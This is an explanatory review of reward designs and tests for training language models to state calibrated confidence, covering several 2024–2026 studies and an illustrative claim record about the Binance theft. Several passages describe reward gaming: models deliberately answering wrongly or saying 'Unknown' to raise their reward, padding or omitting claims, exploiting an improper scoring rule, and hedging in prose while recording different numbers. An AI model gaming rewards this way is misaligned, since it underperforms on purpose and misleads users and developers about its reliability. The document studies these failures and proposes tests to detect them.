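A small change to the formula can let a model earn a higher reward by making deliberate mistakes. Tan, Lin and colleagues compared a range of rewards on the same models and questions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent, under five of the rewards that include a point for a correct answer, and under the squared error alone.

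| Reward | Can a model gain by answering wrongly? | Mathematics (DeepMath), easy | HotpotQA with sources removed, easy | HotpotQA with sources removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | no | 53.1 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Squared error only | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Right or wrong, minus twice the squared error | yes | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Right or wrong, minus a logarithmic penalty | yes | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
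| Right or wrong, minus the squared error (RLCR) | no | 51.1 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid of squared and logarithmic | no | 33.1 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

Doubling the squared-error penalty lets a model game the reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right now receives an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. At p = 0.2, the average is −0.12, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, receives 0. On HotpotQA, this reward cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which suggests that the model was choosing which questions to give up on. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

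The model gives that response, which may look honest, even to some questions it would have answered correctly if it had tried. A research assistant trained this way might stop investigating motives altogether.

The rewards that can be gamed don't always do harm. On the standard version of HotpotQA, with no sources removed, doubling the squared error gave 65.1 per cent accuracy, against 65.7 for the right-or-wrong reward. A developer who tested only on questions with good evidence would therefore miss the problem.

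A proof that honesty maximizes expected reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest models. The hybrid reward passes Tan and colleagues' mathematical test, yet it lowered accuracy on the easy mathematics questions by 20 percentage points, possibly because it gives very little reward for trying. When a model has a 0.2 chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest attempt is about 0.02, compared with 0.04 under RLCR. RLCR did little harm to accuracy here, but it nearly halved the accuracy of the same small model when Xuan and colleagues trained that model to search. They noted that when the stated probability is 0, a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one, and suspected that this makes learning sensitive to the choice of training questions.

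#### Leaning towards too much or too little confidence

Under RLCR, stating 0.8 when the true chance is 0.6 lowers the expected reward by 0.04, the same amount as stating 0.4. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other. The expected reward is still highest when the model states the true probability, so the unequal penalties matter only when it states something else. In general, models trained with rewards that penalize overconfidence more were less overconfident, and the right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfidence. A developer could use such a reward to make a model err toward underconfidence when it accuses someone.

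All these experiments used models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and questions with one short answer. Tan and colleagues leave open what a model should do when there isn't enough evidence to answer a question. It could answer "not enough information" with a probability of 1, or give its best guess with a probability near 0. For a claim about motive, the guess may be more useful, as long as the reader sees how weak it is.

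### Probabilities in long texts

A report has no single answer to score, so Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, scored what readers learn from a text. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text can make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. The model first learns from examples to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to the forecasts that readers make from its text. Other models stood in for the readers during training because hiring people to make all those forecasts would have been too expensive.

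The trained model improved the calibration of real people's forecasts, and its answers roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of those from strong models trained for factual accuracy. The benefit carried over to science questions and, without further training, to biographies. But the score depends on which questions readers are asked. If no reader is asked about the motive for a break-in, a model can state the motive with complete certainty without lowering its score.

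#### A score for every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a language model with access to evidence grades how accurate each sentence is, also from 0 to 10. After dividing both numbers by 10, the main part of the reward for a sentence is

f × ln(q) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)

where f is the accuracy grade and q the stated confidence. The logarithm is much harsher than the squared error on mistakes made with near-certainty. For a completely false sentence, raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6, while the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. In the researchers' tests, the logarithmic reward also produced better calibration than a squared or a simple absolute difference.

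The tests of Llama 3 8B used texts about topics like those in its training set and biographies, which it had not trained on. The table covers a test in which the model only rated the sentences in fixed texts. A correlation of 1 would mean that it ranked the sentences exactly in order of accuracy.

| Method | Familiar topics: calibration error | Correlation | Biographies: calibration error | Correlation |
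|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ (compares many sampled answers) | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Imitating good examples | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning (LoVeC) | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

On familiar topics, prompting alone gave a low calibration error because the model's usual score happened to be close to the average accuracy of those texts. The scores' correlation with accuracy was only 0.09, so they hardly helped to find the inaccurate sentences. On the biographies, average accuracy was different and the error quadrupled.

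Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the calibration error, but it ranked sentences no better than LUQ. Its practical advantage is speed, since LUQ needs many extra answers and took about 20 times as long. Combining a version of LoVeC with LUQ improved the correlation by about 0.05, so the two methods capture partly different information.

LoVeC's reward also favors leaving out doubtful claims. If a sentence has a 0.6 chance of being true, a model that reports that probability loses 0.67 points on average, but it loses almost nothing on an obviously true sentence. Zhang and colleagues added other rewards, including one for informativeness, and found that the length and accuracy of the texts held steady. They did not separately examine the kinds of claims that tend to be doubtful, such as claims about motive.

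The accuracy grade is also a problem because it treats partial truth like uncertainty. Suppose a model writes, "The rival broke into the port's computers to copy the customer list," and the grader gives this 5 out of 10 because the break-in is certain and the motive is wrong. The best confidence score is then 5, though 5 is wrong for both claims. Even a perfectly calibrated score for a whole sentence combines its separate claims into one number.

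### Weighing evidence for 96,000 hypotheses

RLCR and LoVeC teach a model to rate its own answers. A research assistant also has to judge claims that other people have made, using evidence that points to them only indirectly. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this with a benchmark called EDB-Bio. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three areas:

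- **Drugs and genes.** Does a certain drug raise or lower the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells?
- **Gene dependency.** Does a line of cancer cells need a certain gene to grow?
- **Genetic variants.** Does a certain variant shift a human trait, such as height, in a certain direction?

For each hypothesis, the researchers hid the known result of the experiment that tested it and showed the model up to 16 results from other experiments, such as the effect of a related drug on the same gene. The model had to state the probability that the hidden result supported the hypothesis. The hidden results supported half of the hypotheses, and a forecaster who always said 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25.

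GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had Brier scores that were not significantly better than that. Yet their discrimination was 0.74 and 0.75, so they could tell fairly well which hypotheses were more likely to be true. Their probabilities were consistently too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence.

Some of that doubt may have been reasonable. The original data was not evenly split, and the researchers selected hypotheses to make it so. A model that had learned that most drugs don't affect most genes would start too low on this test. Telling the models to start from 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination. Rescaling their answers afterwards improved calibration more, but it requires hypotheses with known results and can't improve discrimination.

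#### The trained models

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and called them Ibis0. One stated a probability immediately, one reasoned first, and one was a classifier that produced a number directly instead of writing it. The first two were trained with the reward 1 − (q − c)², where q is the stated probability and c is 1 if the hidden result supported the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. This reward didn't need an extra point for being right, because the researchers supplied the hypothesis, so the model couldn't replace it with one that was certain to be false.

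The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, and the best discrimination, 0.82. The two versions that wrote their probabilities were the best calibrated, with an error of 0.032 compared with 0.066 for the classifier. Reasoning before answering had helped the untrained model but did not help further after training.

Ibis0 had been trained on tens of thousands of examples from the same sources, including the even split, while the commercial models had been given none. The comparison shows that training helps a great deal on this task, but not that Qwen3 is better than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 at weighing evidence in general.

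#### What transferred to a new area

Igoe and colleagues checked how much of the skill was general by training the classifier on two areas and testing it on the third. It kept 70 per cent of the fully trained model's performance on drugs and genes, as measured by the Brier score, but only 26 per cent on genetic variants. Its calibration transferred, so its probabilities were still about the right size, but it lost much of its discrimination, the ability to tell which hypotheses were true.

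Even the transfer of calibration may be partly due to the benchmark's design. All three areas had the same even split, so a model that learned to keep its average probability near 0.5 would look well calibrated in each of them. Claims in a research report have no such balance. A report's occurrence claims may be nearly all true while most of its effect claims are false, and a model that assumed the wrong base rate for either type would be miscalibrated.

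#### Weight of evidence

EDB-Bio reveals the evidence one result at a time, which makes it possible to measure how far each result moves the model. The *weight of evidence* is the change in log-odds:

w = log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the probability before the result and p₂ the probability after it. With logarithms to base 10, multiplying the difference by 10 gives the weight in *decibans*. Suppose a malware analysis raises the probability that a rival attacked the port from 0.50 to 0.80. The odds go from 1 to 4, so the weight is 10 × log₁₀(4) = 6 decibans. Going from 0.80 to 0.94 multiplies the odds by about 4 again, so it also takes 6 decibans, even though the probability rises by only 14 points. Weight of evidence therefore allows a fair comparison between models that started from different probabilities.

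Igoe and colleagues checked whether the size of each change matched what the hidden results justified. A score of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower score means the model overreacted. The untrained Qwen3 scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its changes were about eight times too large. The Ibis0 version that answered immediately scored 0.89, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored in between.

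The classifier scored only 0.41 despite having the best Brier score. If it had moved from 0.50 to 0.91, a change of 10 decibans, the evidence would on average have justified a change of only 4.1 decibans, to 0.72. It was also the version of Ibis0 most affected by which result came first. Developers can't assume that a model with accurate final probabilities has handled each piece of evidence well, and its updates could badly mislead a user who wants to know how much one new source matters.

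Models also differed from experts in which evidence they treated as most relevant. On drugs and genes, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to measurements closer to the hypothesis.

#### Choosing what to look up next

Good probabilities can also help a model decide which evidence to look for. In a further test, the models could choose which of 16 results to reveal. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to calculate how much each result was expected to reduce the uncertainty, then revealed the one with the largest expected reduction. The first result chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.062 bits for the best model when asked to choose for itself. Completely settling a question with 50/50 odds would remove 1 bit.

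The comparison favours Ibis0, because one of its versions also supplied the probabilities used to measure uncertainty. Its advantage over Claude Opus 5 was slight when the researchers used the probability given to the true answer instead. Ibis0 did no better than other models when simply asked to choose, so the benefit came from using its probabilities in an explicit calculation. A research assistant could make a similar calculation before its next search, though it would have to predict what the search might find.

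EDB-Bio presents its evidence as short, standardized summaries of experiments. A research assistant works with articles that contradict, copy and misquote each other, and nobody has yet tested whether the trained skill carries over to such articles.

### What a good average can hide

Like any training on flawed labels, these rewards teach a model to predict its grader's mistakes. RLCR's HotpotQA training marked an answer right only if it matched the answer key exactly, so a correct answer worded differently counted as wrong. A model can get a higher reward by lowering its probability for answers that people word in many different ways. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors may affect a model's confidence. If a grader accepts any motive an official has asserted, the model will learn to predict what officials assert.

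Questions with several right answers cause a different error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers rises, models are right more often but their estimated confidence falls. Nearly all the calibration methods it tested failed when questions with one right answer were mixed with questions with several, as they routinely are in research reports. Suppose malware, a strike and a storm all helped to delay the ships, and a model asked for a cause names each in about a third of its attempts. Its confidence in each, measured by agreement among attempts, is only about 0.33, although all three answers are right. The paper proposes adding the probabilities of several leading answers to correct this.

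Pooled results can also hide miscalibration on one kind of claim. Suppose a model makes 800 occurrence claims, of which 95 per cent are true, and 200 intent claims, of which 70 per cent are true. If it states a probability of 0.9 for every claim, it is calibrated on average but overstates the probability of the intent claims by 0.20.

RLCR's formula does reward the model for separating the two kinds, but not by much. Stating 0.95 and 0.70 instead of 0.9 throughout would raise the average reward by

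0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010

Getting one more claim in every hundred right would raise the training score by about 0.018. Training therefore rewards a model more for gaining one percentage point of accuracy than for correcting all of its claims about motive. The pressure to correct a type of claim is weaker when that type is rarer in the training data.

Averages hide similar differences between languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3's average confidence in English differed from its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Its confidence in English was 23.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but in other languages it was only 6.3 points higher on average.

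*Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that requires stated probabilities to be accurate within each of many groups as well as overall. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, using clues from their written reasoning. If the groups were claim types, the model in the example would fail, because its intent claims would be checked separately. But the developer would need enough reliably labeled intent claims to measure the error in that group.

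## How can a model be trained and tested to give each kind of claim its own confidence?

A developer could have the model fill in a record for each important claim before it writes the report. The record would give the claim type, the source, the supporting passage, a probability, a confidence level and the other claims it depends on. A program can score these fields one by one, which is much harder to do with prose.

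### A record for the Binance theft

The probabilities in this example are rough judgments for illustration. Each one assumes that the claims in the last column are true.

| No. | Claim | Claim type | Source and passage | Probability | Confidence level | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October | occurrence | Greig: "stealing more than $6.3 billion"; transfers on public ledgers | 0.99 | high | none |
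| 2 | The FBI said that North Korea did it | reported claim | Radcliffe, quoting the FBI: "was responsible for the theft" | 0.99 | high | none |
| 3 | North Korea did it | attribution | Greig: the FBI's list of TraderTraitor's wallets; tracing firms' wallet matches | 0.93 | moderate | 1 |
| 4 | North Korea wanted the money for weapons | intent | Greig, quoting Kaiser: "uses stolen money to fund its weapons" | 0.55 | low | 3 |
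| 5 | The theft would have failed without Binance's AI tool | effect | none; Constantin reports only that the hackers used the tool | 0.30 | low | 1 |

The passages make the weak claims easy to find. Kaiser's remark is about how North Korea spends stolen money in general, and claim 5 has no supporting passage. A model can fill in this column properly only if it has read the pages. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test, instructions to respect the evidence worked best when the models also had the full documents.

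The broader claim that North Korea wanted money would need its own record. Radcliffe writes that US authorities have linked TraderTraitor to thefts meant to raise revenue for the regime. This claim should have a higher probability than claim 4, because it would be true whether North Korea wanted the money for weapons or for something else.

The source column should also show when evidence is circular. Greig cites a Chainalysis figure that North Korea is responsible for almost 90 per cent of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. This may be circular evidence for claim 3, because Chainalysis published the figure on the weekend after the theft. If the total includes the Binance money, the figure depends on the assumption that North Korea took it.

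A program can do the multiplication. Claim 3 has an overall probability of 0.99 × 0.93 = 0.92, and claim 4 has 0.92 × 0.55 = 0.51. Because the model never writes the 0.51, it can't make the motive more probable than the attribution. The program can update the 0.51 whenever new evidence changes the probability of claim 3.

Each record also needs a date. Binance first said that the theft began with one engineer's laptop, then reported "additional points of breach", according to Greig. A claim about the theft's cause would have needed revising within days, while claim 1 would not.

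### One score for the answer, or one for each claim?

Suppose a developer scores each answer as a whole and counts it as right only if every claim in it is true. A model that states a single probability then scores best by stating the chance that claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 are all true. If the tool's importance doesn't depend on who used it or why, that chance is 0.99 × 0.93 × 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.15, which is far too low as a confidence level for the theft or the attribution alone.

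Asking for separate probabilities doesn't help if the developer still scores only their product. For example, if two independent claims have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36. A model that states those probabilities correctly would get the same reward as one that swaps them or states 0.6 for both.

A sum of proper scores doesn't have this problem. With squared error, the reward is

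R = −Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the stated probability of claim i, cᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and wᵢ is the claim's weight. If the true probability is pᵢ, the expected reward is

−Σ wᵢ[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)²]

As with RLCR, the expected reward is highest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. This is true even if the claims depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In the example, with equal weights, stating 0.6 twice lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and swapping the probabilities lowers it by 0.50.

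The developer should score claim 4 only if North Korea did rob Binance, because the claim's probability assumes that it did. Intent claims probably need a higher weight than occurrence claims, because they are usually rarer and would otherwise have little effect on training.

The confidence level needs its own score. It should indicate how much a probability could change with new evidence, so a developer could hide some of the sources, have the model give each claim a probability and a confidence level, and then reveal the rest and have it update the probabilities. Among claims first given a probability of 0.8, the probability should change less for those rated "high" confidence than for those rated "low". A model could game this test by never changing its probabilities, so the developer should also score the final probabilities, which will be less accurate if the model ignores good evidence.

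#### Letting the model choose its claims

Summing a squared-error score over claims rewards honest confidence only when the list of claims is fixed. When Tan and colleagues trained models on squared error alone, the models learned to give wrong answers with a confidence of 0, which makes the squared error zero. A model that writes its own claims can improve its score more easily. If each claim subtracts its squared error from the score, the model can leave out doubtful claims. If each claim adds 1 minus its squared error, the model can gain a full point by adding an obvious claim, such as "Binance has computers", with a confidence of 1.

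CURE, the system in Liu and Wang's *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), lists claims with a probability for each. In one stage of training, a true claim gains 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is above 0.6. This discourages padding, but it would also remove claim 4, even if the user had asked why North Korea stole the money.

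A safer method is to fix the questions in advance. For each case, the developer would ask what happened, who did it, why, and what difference it made. The model would have to answer every question, and a reward such as RLCR would score both the answer and the probability the model assigned to it. The reward could subtract points for any other claims in the report, but not add them.

#### Why a good formula may still train badly

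Liu and Wang also tried a reward that gave a point for each true claim plus a squared-error score for each stated probability, minus a penalty. The model would have maximized its expected reward by stating its actual confidence, but about 95 per cent of its stated probabilities ended up above 0.9.

One reason they give is that most claims were true late in training, so high confidence was usually rewarded. The other is that the training method compares whole answers to the same question, and these contain different claims, so one answer may beat another because its claims are better, even if its probabilities are worse.

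Liu and Wang's solution was to have another model correct only the probabilities in an answer and the reasoning about them, leaving the claims unchanged. They then trained the first model to prefer the corrected version. Finally, they rewarded accuracy, but applied the reward only to the wording of the claims so that it wouldn't affect the probabilities. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of general questions.

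| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before confidence training | 78.1 | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| One combined reward | 83.9 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Corrected pairs | 82.5 | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Corrected pairs, then accuracy | 84.4 | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Training on the corrected pairs made the probabilities better at separating true claims from false ones, but they were still poorly calibrated. A model with the same 84.4 per cent accuracy that stated 0.844 for every claim would have a Brier score of 0.13, clearly better than the trained model's 0.195 (lower is better). One likely cause is that the model that corrected the probabilities moved them above 0.8 for supported claims, to about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones, so the trained model had no examples showing when a value such as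 0.7 was right.

### A reward for each part of a record

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to produce something close to a claim record. Given a claim and a source, SEVA matches parts of the claim to passages in the source, reasons through them, gives a verdict with a confidence score, and names the type of any error it finds. In one example, the claim was that 60 per cent of participants "significantly improved", but the source mentioned only improvement. SEVA rejected the claim with a confidence of 0.85 and suggested removing "significantly".

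The model learned first from about 5,000 worked examples and then through reinforcement learning. One version earned a point only for the right verdict. Another earned separate rewards for the format, the matched passages, the reasoning, the verdict and the diagnosis of the error. F1 measures the accuracy of the verdicts, out of 100.

| Training | F1 | Answers in a valid format (%) |
|---|---|---|
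| Worked examples only | 64.9 | 72 |
| Then yes-or-no reward | below 65 | about 72 |
| Then a reward for each component | 69.0 | 100 |

Yuan, Nian and colleagues attribute the stall to the training method, which compares eight answers to the same question and updates the model based on the differences in their rewards. They argue that a yes-or-no reward gives nearly all eight the same score. But 37 per cent of answers earned the point at the start. If each answer had that chance independently, all eight would fail only 0.63⁸ = 2.5 per cent of the time. The model may instead have given the same verdict in all eight answers to a question, so that they were all right or all wrong.

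A yes-or-no reward greatly improved a model's accuracy on short questions in an experiment by Damani and colleagues, so training with such rewards doesn't always stall. SEVA is evidence that separate rewards can help with structured output, but it doesn't prove that they are always necessary.

The separate rewards also checked less than their names suggest. After training, the passage matches scored 0.997 out of 1, but the formula gives full marks if the fields contain text of a reasonable length and a valid label, even if the quoted passage isn't in the source. For a claim record, a program should check that the quotation appears in the source, and a judge should then decide whether it supports the claim.

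#### SEVA's confidence term

SEVA's reward also includes a term for confidence. If the model's confidence is q, it gains 0.15q for a right verdict and loses 0.10q for a wrong one. With a chance p of being right, it can expect

0.15pq − 0.10(1 − p)q = q(0.25p − 0.10)

This is a straight line in q. If p is above 0.4, the line slopes upward and the model does best by stating 1. If p is below 0.4, it does best by stating 0. The model never gains by stating 0.6 or 0.7, so the scoring rule is not proper.

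SEVA chooses between only two verdicts, so it always assigns the more likely one a probability of at least 0.5. Its best policy is therefore to state complete confidence every time. Yuan, Nian and colleagues call the confidence "calibrated", but they evaluated accuracy and the quality of the structure, not calibration.

Tan and colleagues prove a condition that would have caught this. If f(q) is the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, then

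f′(q) / (q − 1) = g′(q) / q

must hold for every q. For SEVA, the left side is 0.15 / (q − 1) and the right side is −0.10 / q, and they are equal only at q = 0.4. Making the penalty larger would move the threshold from 0.4 to some other value without fixing the problem. A reward of 0.15[1 − (1 − q)²] for a right verdict and −0.15q² for a wrong one meets the condition and has a similar size.

### Confidence marks in finished reports

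*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) introduces a research assistant that puts confidence scores in the text of its reports. The assistant breaks a topic into sections and questions, then reasons, searches and reads, updating its confidence as it goes. In a published example about famous investors, the scores include 8 for the claim that Duan Yongping refuses to buy what he doesn't understand and 3 for several claims about Warren Buffett.

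Some marks cover more than one claim type. One sentence in the example gives the share of Buffett's portfolio invested in Apple and says that Apple's stock buybacks helped it grow. The whole sentence gets a 3, although a reader could look up the share in a public filing but would need an analysis to check the effect of the buybacks.

A worse problem in the example's search log is that the model raised its confidence without new evidence. Its confidence was 3 after a search returned a one-sentence summary of Duan's principles. It then opened that result, got the same sentence, and raised its confidence to 8. A test that gives the model the same passage twice would catch this error.

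Yuan, Wang and Lei describe the score as a measure of how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not as a probability. That makes it a confidence level, but they tested it as a probability. On a set of search questions, its normalized calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet. They did not test whether the marks in the reports were accurate. They say in the abstract that the method increases users' trust, but their experiments measured only answers to questions and the quality of reports.

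### Rewards based on evidence

A reward for a research report usually depends on a rubric, a list of things the report should contain. If a model writes the rubric from the question alone, it may overlook important evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence first. Its program divides a topic into smaller questions, finds documents for each one, and then writes the research question and a rubric of about seven criteria.

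An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 9,000 of these questions scored 68.3 on average across three benchmarks. This was about the same as the best comparable open model, with less than a tenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

They also tested the rubrics directly by copying reports on 750 questions and adding three to five false details to each copy, such as wrong names or dates. The evidence-based rubric scored the original higher than the copy in 93.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 86.8 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results.

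DeepRubric does not require the model to give probabilities, and its rubrics are weakest on comparison and reasoning, where a claim record would need them most. About 58 per cent of the criteria are factual and come with supporting documents. The rest, which cover comparison and reasoning, have no documents attached, so a judge checking "the report explains why the attack happened" could reward any fluent explanation. A developer could adapt the method by giving each case separate branches for the event, the actor, the motive and the effect, and attaching documents to all of them. If the program found no evidence for a motive, the criterion would be that the report says so.

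### Where could labels for intent and effect come from?

The best source for training is probably constructed cases, because whoever writes them knows the answers. Suppose a developer simulates break-ins in which the intruder wants money 60 per cent of the time and trade secrets 40 per cent. Intruders after money copy the customer list in 30 per cent of cases, and those after secrets do so in 90 per cent. If the list was copied and there is no other evidence, the chance that the intruder wanted secrets is

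(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.67

The developer can compare the model's answer with both the exact probability and what the intruder wanted in that case. Effects are also easy to label in a simulation, because the developer can run it again without the break-in and see whether the ships still leave late.

But a model may learn the habits of the simulation, such as how often its intruders want secrets. The choice of training cases can also change which details the model focuses on. Yuan, Nian and colleagues gave a larger version of SEVA extra training on constructed errors chosen to target its weaknesses. Its F1 rose by 14.9 points on one benchmark and fell by 12.4 on another. In one case, it began accepting a claim it had previously rejected, that carrots "significantly" improve healthy adults' night vision. The researchers think the extra training had made it focus on names and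 numbers. Training mainly on errors in names and numbers may therefore make a model worse at judging claims about effects.

Documents with published confidence levels are another source of labels. Medical panels that use GRADE rate evidence that anyone can read, so a model could try to predict the rating from the same trials. A model can learn confidence levels from these labels, but not whether the claims are true. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference is less suitable because its judgments about intent relied on classified reports, so a model trained on it would learn what intelligence agencies tend to say. Where experts give different ratings, as the CIA and NSA did for the judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump, the label should keep both.

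Later replications can supply labels for claims about effects. A developer would show the model only what was available before the replication and ask for the probability that the effect would appear again. But replicated studies aren't a random sample, and a small replication can miss a real effect. Replications provide little evidence about motives. Court testimony and newly opened archives sometimes settle questions of motive, often decades later. There are probably too few such cases to train on, so they would be more useful for testing whether a model trained on constructed cases can judge real ones.

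### Paired tests

A model could do well on all of these labels and still let its confidence in one claim affect its confidence in the others. A tester could check for this by writing a file of evidence about an invented case, then making a copy that changes the evidence for only one claim type. The model would fill in its records for each version in a separate conversation.

For the break-in at the port, four changes would be enough:

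- **Occurrence.** A note from the port explains that the suspicious log entries came from a planned security exercise.
- **Attribution.** An analyst finds that several gangs use the malware, when the original file linked it only to the rival.
- **Intent.** A memo in which the rival's managers discuss the customer list becomes a memo about hiring.
- **Effect.** A maintenance log shows that the cranes broke down before the break-in.

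A hypothetical model might do the following after the attribution change. As in the Binance records, each probability is conditional on the claims it depends on being true.

| Claim | Original file | Right answer after the change | Model's answer | Unwarranted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke in | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| The rival did it | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | not counted |
| The rival wanted the customer list | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
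| The break-in caused the delays | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The average spillover is (0.08 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.11. The model also lowered the attribution by 0.30 when it should have lowered it by 0.40. A tester needs both figures, because a model that never changes any probability has no spillover.

The overall probability that the rival broke in to get the list should still fall, because it depends on the attribution. Only movement beyond that fall counts as spillover. Some movement will also be random, so the tester should run the original file several times and compare the spillover with the usual difference between runs.

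Changing the evidence for only one claim is hard. A memo about the customer list is evidence of motive, but it also makes the rival a more likely suspect. To account for this, the tester can build the case from known probabilities, as in the simulation, and calculate how much confidence in each claim should change.

Existing tests use parts of this design. Jhang varied whether a model had learned a fact or only heard it from someone, and Igoe and colleagues revealed experimental results one at a time and measured the weight of evidence. Both studies tracked the probability of a single statement. Zhu and colleagues used paired reports, but they changed the report instead of the evidence and compared total scores.

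### Problems that training could create

A model might learn to hedge everything. The score for each claim discourages this in the records, since stating 0.5 for a claim with a 0.98 chance of being true raises the expected squared error from 0.02 to 0.25. But the model could still hedge in the report itself. To check for this, a second model could read only the report and estimate how probable each claim sounds. The developer would then penalize any large gap between this estimate and the recorded probability, in either direction.

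The model could also learn a rule of thumb, such as giving every claim about a motive a confidence of 0.5. This rule would look perfectly calibrated if half of the motives in the training cases were correct. The cases therefore need some motives with excellent evidence, such as written orders to the intruder, and some events with poor evidence, such as an anonymous rumour of a break-in. Paired tests would also expose the rule, because the model's confidence would stay at 0.5 when the evidence for the motive changed.

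The records don't have to make the report harder to read. The model can keep them in a separate table and write the main judgments in ordinary sentences:

"Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October, and North Korea was very probably behind it. North Korea has spent stolen money on weapons before, but the public evidence doesn't establish that this was the aim of the theft. The hackers used one of Binance's AI tools, but it is unclear whether they needed it."

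A harder problem is that training may change what the model writes without changing what it acts on. It might record a probability of 0.6 that a rival was responsible and then advise the port to accuse the rival in public. A tester can check for this by giving the model decisions with known scores for each outcome. If a correct accusation gains 1 point and a false one loses 3, the port should accuse the rival only when the probability is above 0.75. The tester should ask for the decision in a new conversation, with the same evidence but without the record, so that the model can't copy its earlier number.
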